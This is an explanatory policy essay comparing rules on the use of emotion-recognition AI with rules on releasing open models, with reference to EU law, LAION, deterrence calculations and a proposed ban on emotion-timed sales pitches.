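Rules on how emotion recognition is used don't burden the developers of open models. A ban on scoring employees' emotions, for example, costs LAION nothing and doesn't affect the phone app. But such rules deter people only if they fear getting caught. Suppose secret scoring earns a call centre €700,000 a year, and the fine would be €3.5 million. The centre would expect to lose money only if the chance of a fine in any year were above 20% (0.7 ÷ 3.5). With the maximum fine of €35 million, any chance above 2% would be enough. Regulators could raise the chance by inspecting call centres' software and rewarding employees who report secret scoring. A hidden fraud ring's chance of being fined is close to zero, so larger fines would do little to deter it.

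Rules on release take effect before copies spread, and regulators only have to watch developers instead of every user. However, these rules burden every developer because of the few users who would do harm. They also do nothing about earlier releases. LAION's models will have been public for about two and a half years by the time the EU's high-risk duties begin. A strict rule in one country could also leave publication to developers elsewhere, and regulators would find it much harder to fine an anonymous volunteer abroad than one in Hamburg.

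A rule against releasing an AI system makes sense when testers can find the harm by examining the system. The EU's new ban on sexual images made without consent is an example. Under the amendments, a developer may not supply a system that can foreseeably produce such images without significant technical changes and lacks adequate safeguards. The image itself is the harm, so a tester can check whether the system produces one. Nobody can test an emotion recogniser this way, because the harm lies in what people do with its scores.

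Release rules also suit capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, because someone who plans to spread a virus will ignore a rule on use, and a fine afterwards would come too late to prevent the harm. Özcan and colleagues therefore want the degree of openness to depend on evidence that a model is safe. Another article in Just Security recommends deciding how to release each model based on its risk, instead of trying to keep public information from particular countries.

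For emotion recognition, rules on use are a better main tool than rules on release. Companies that could score millions of people can be found because they need staff, premises and customers, while fraudsters would ignore either kind of rule. The EU's current rules are weakest on sales, where a company can exploit a caller's mood as long as it discloses the scoring and causes no significant harm. Lawmakers could close that gap by banning the use of emotion scores to time or choose a sales pitch, without requiring proof of harm in each case. The ban would not restrict the phone app or the published weights, but it would need to cover text as well, or companies could evade it by scoring transcripts.
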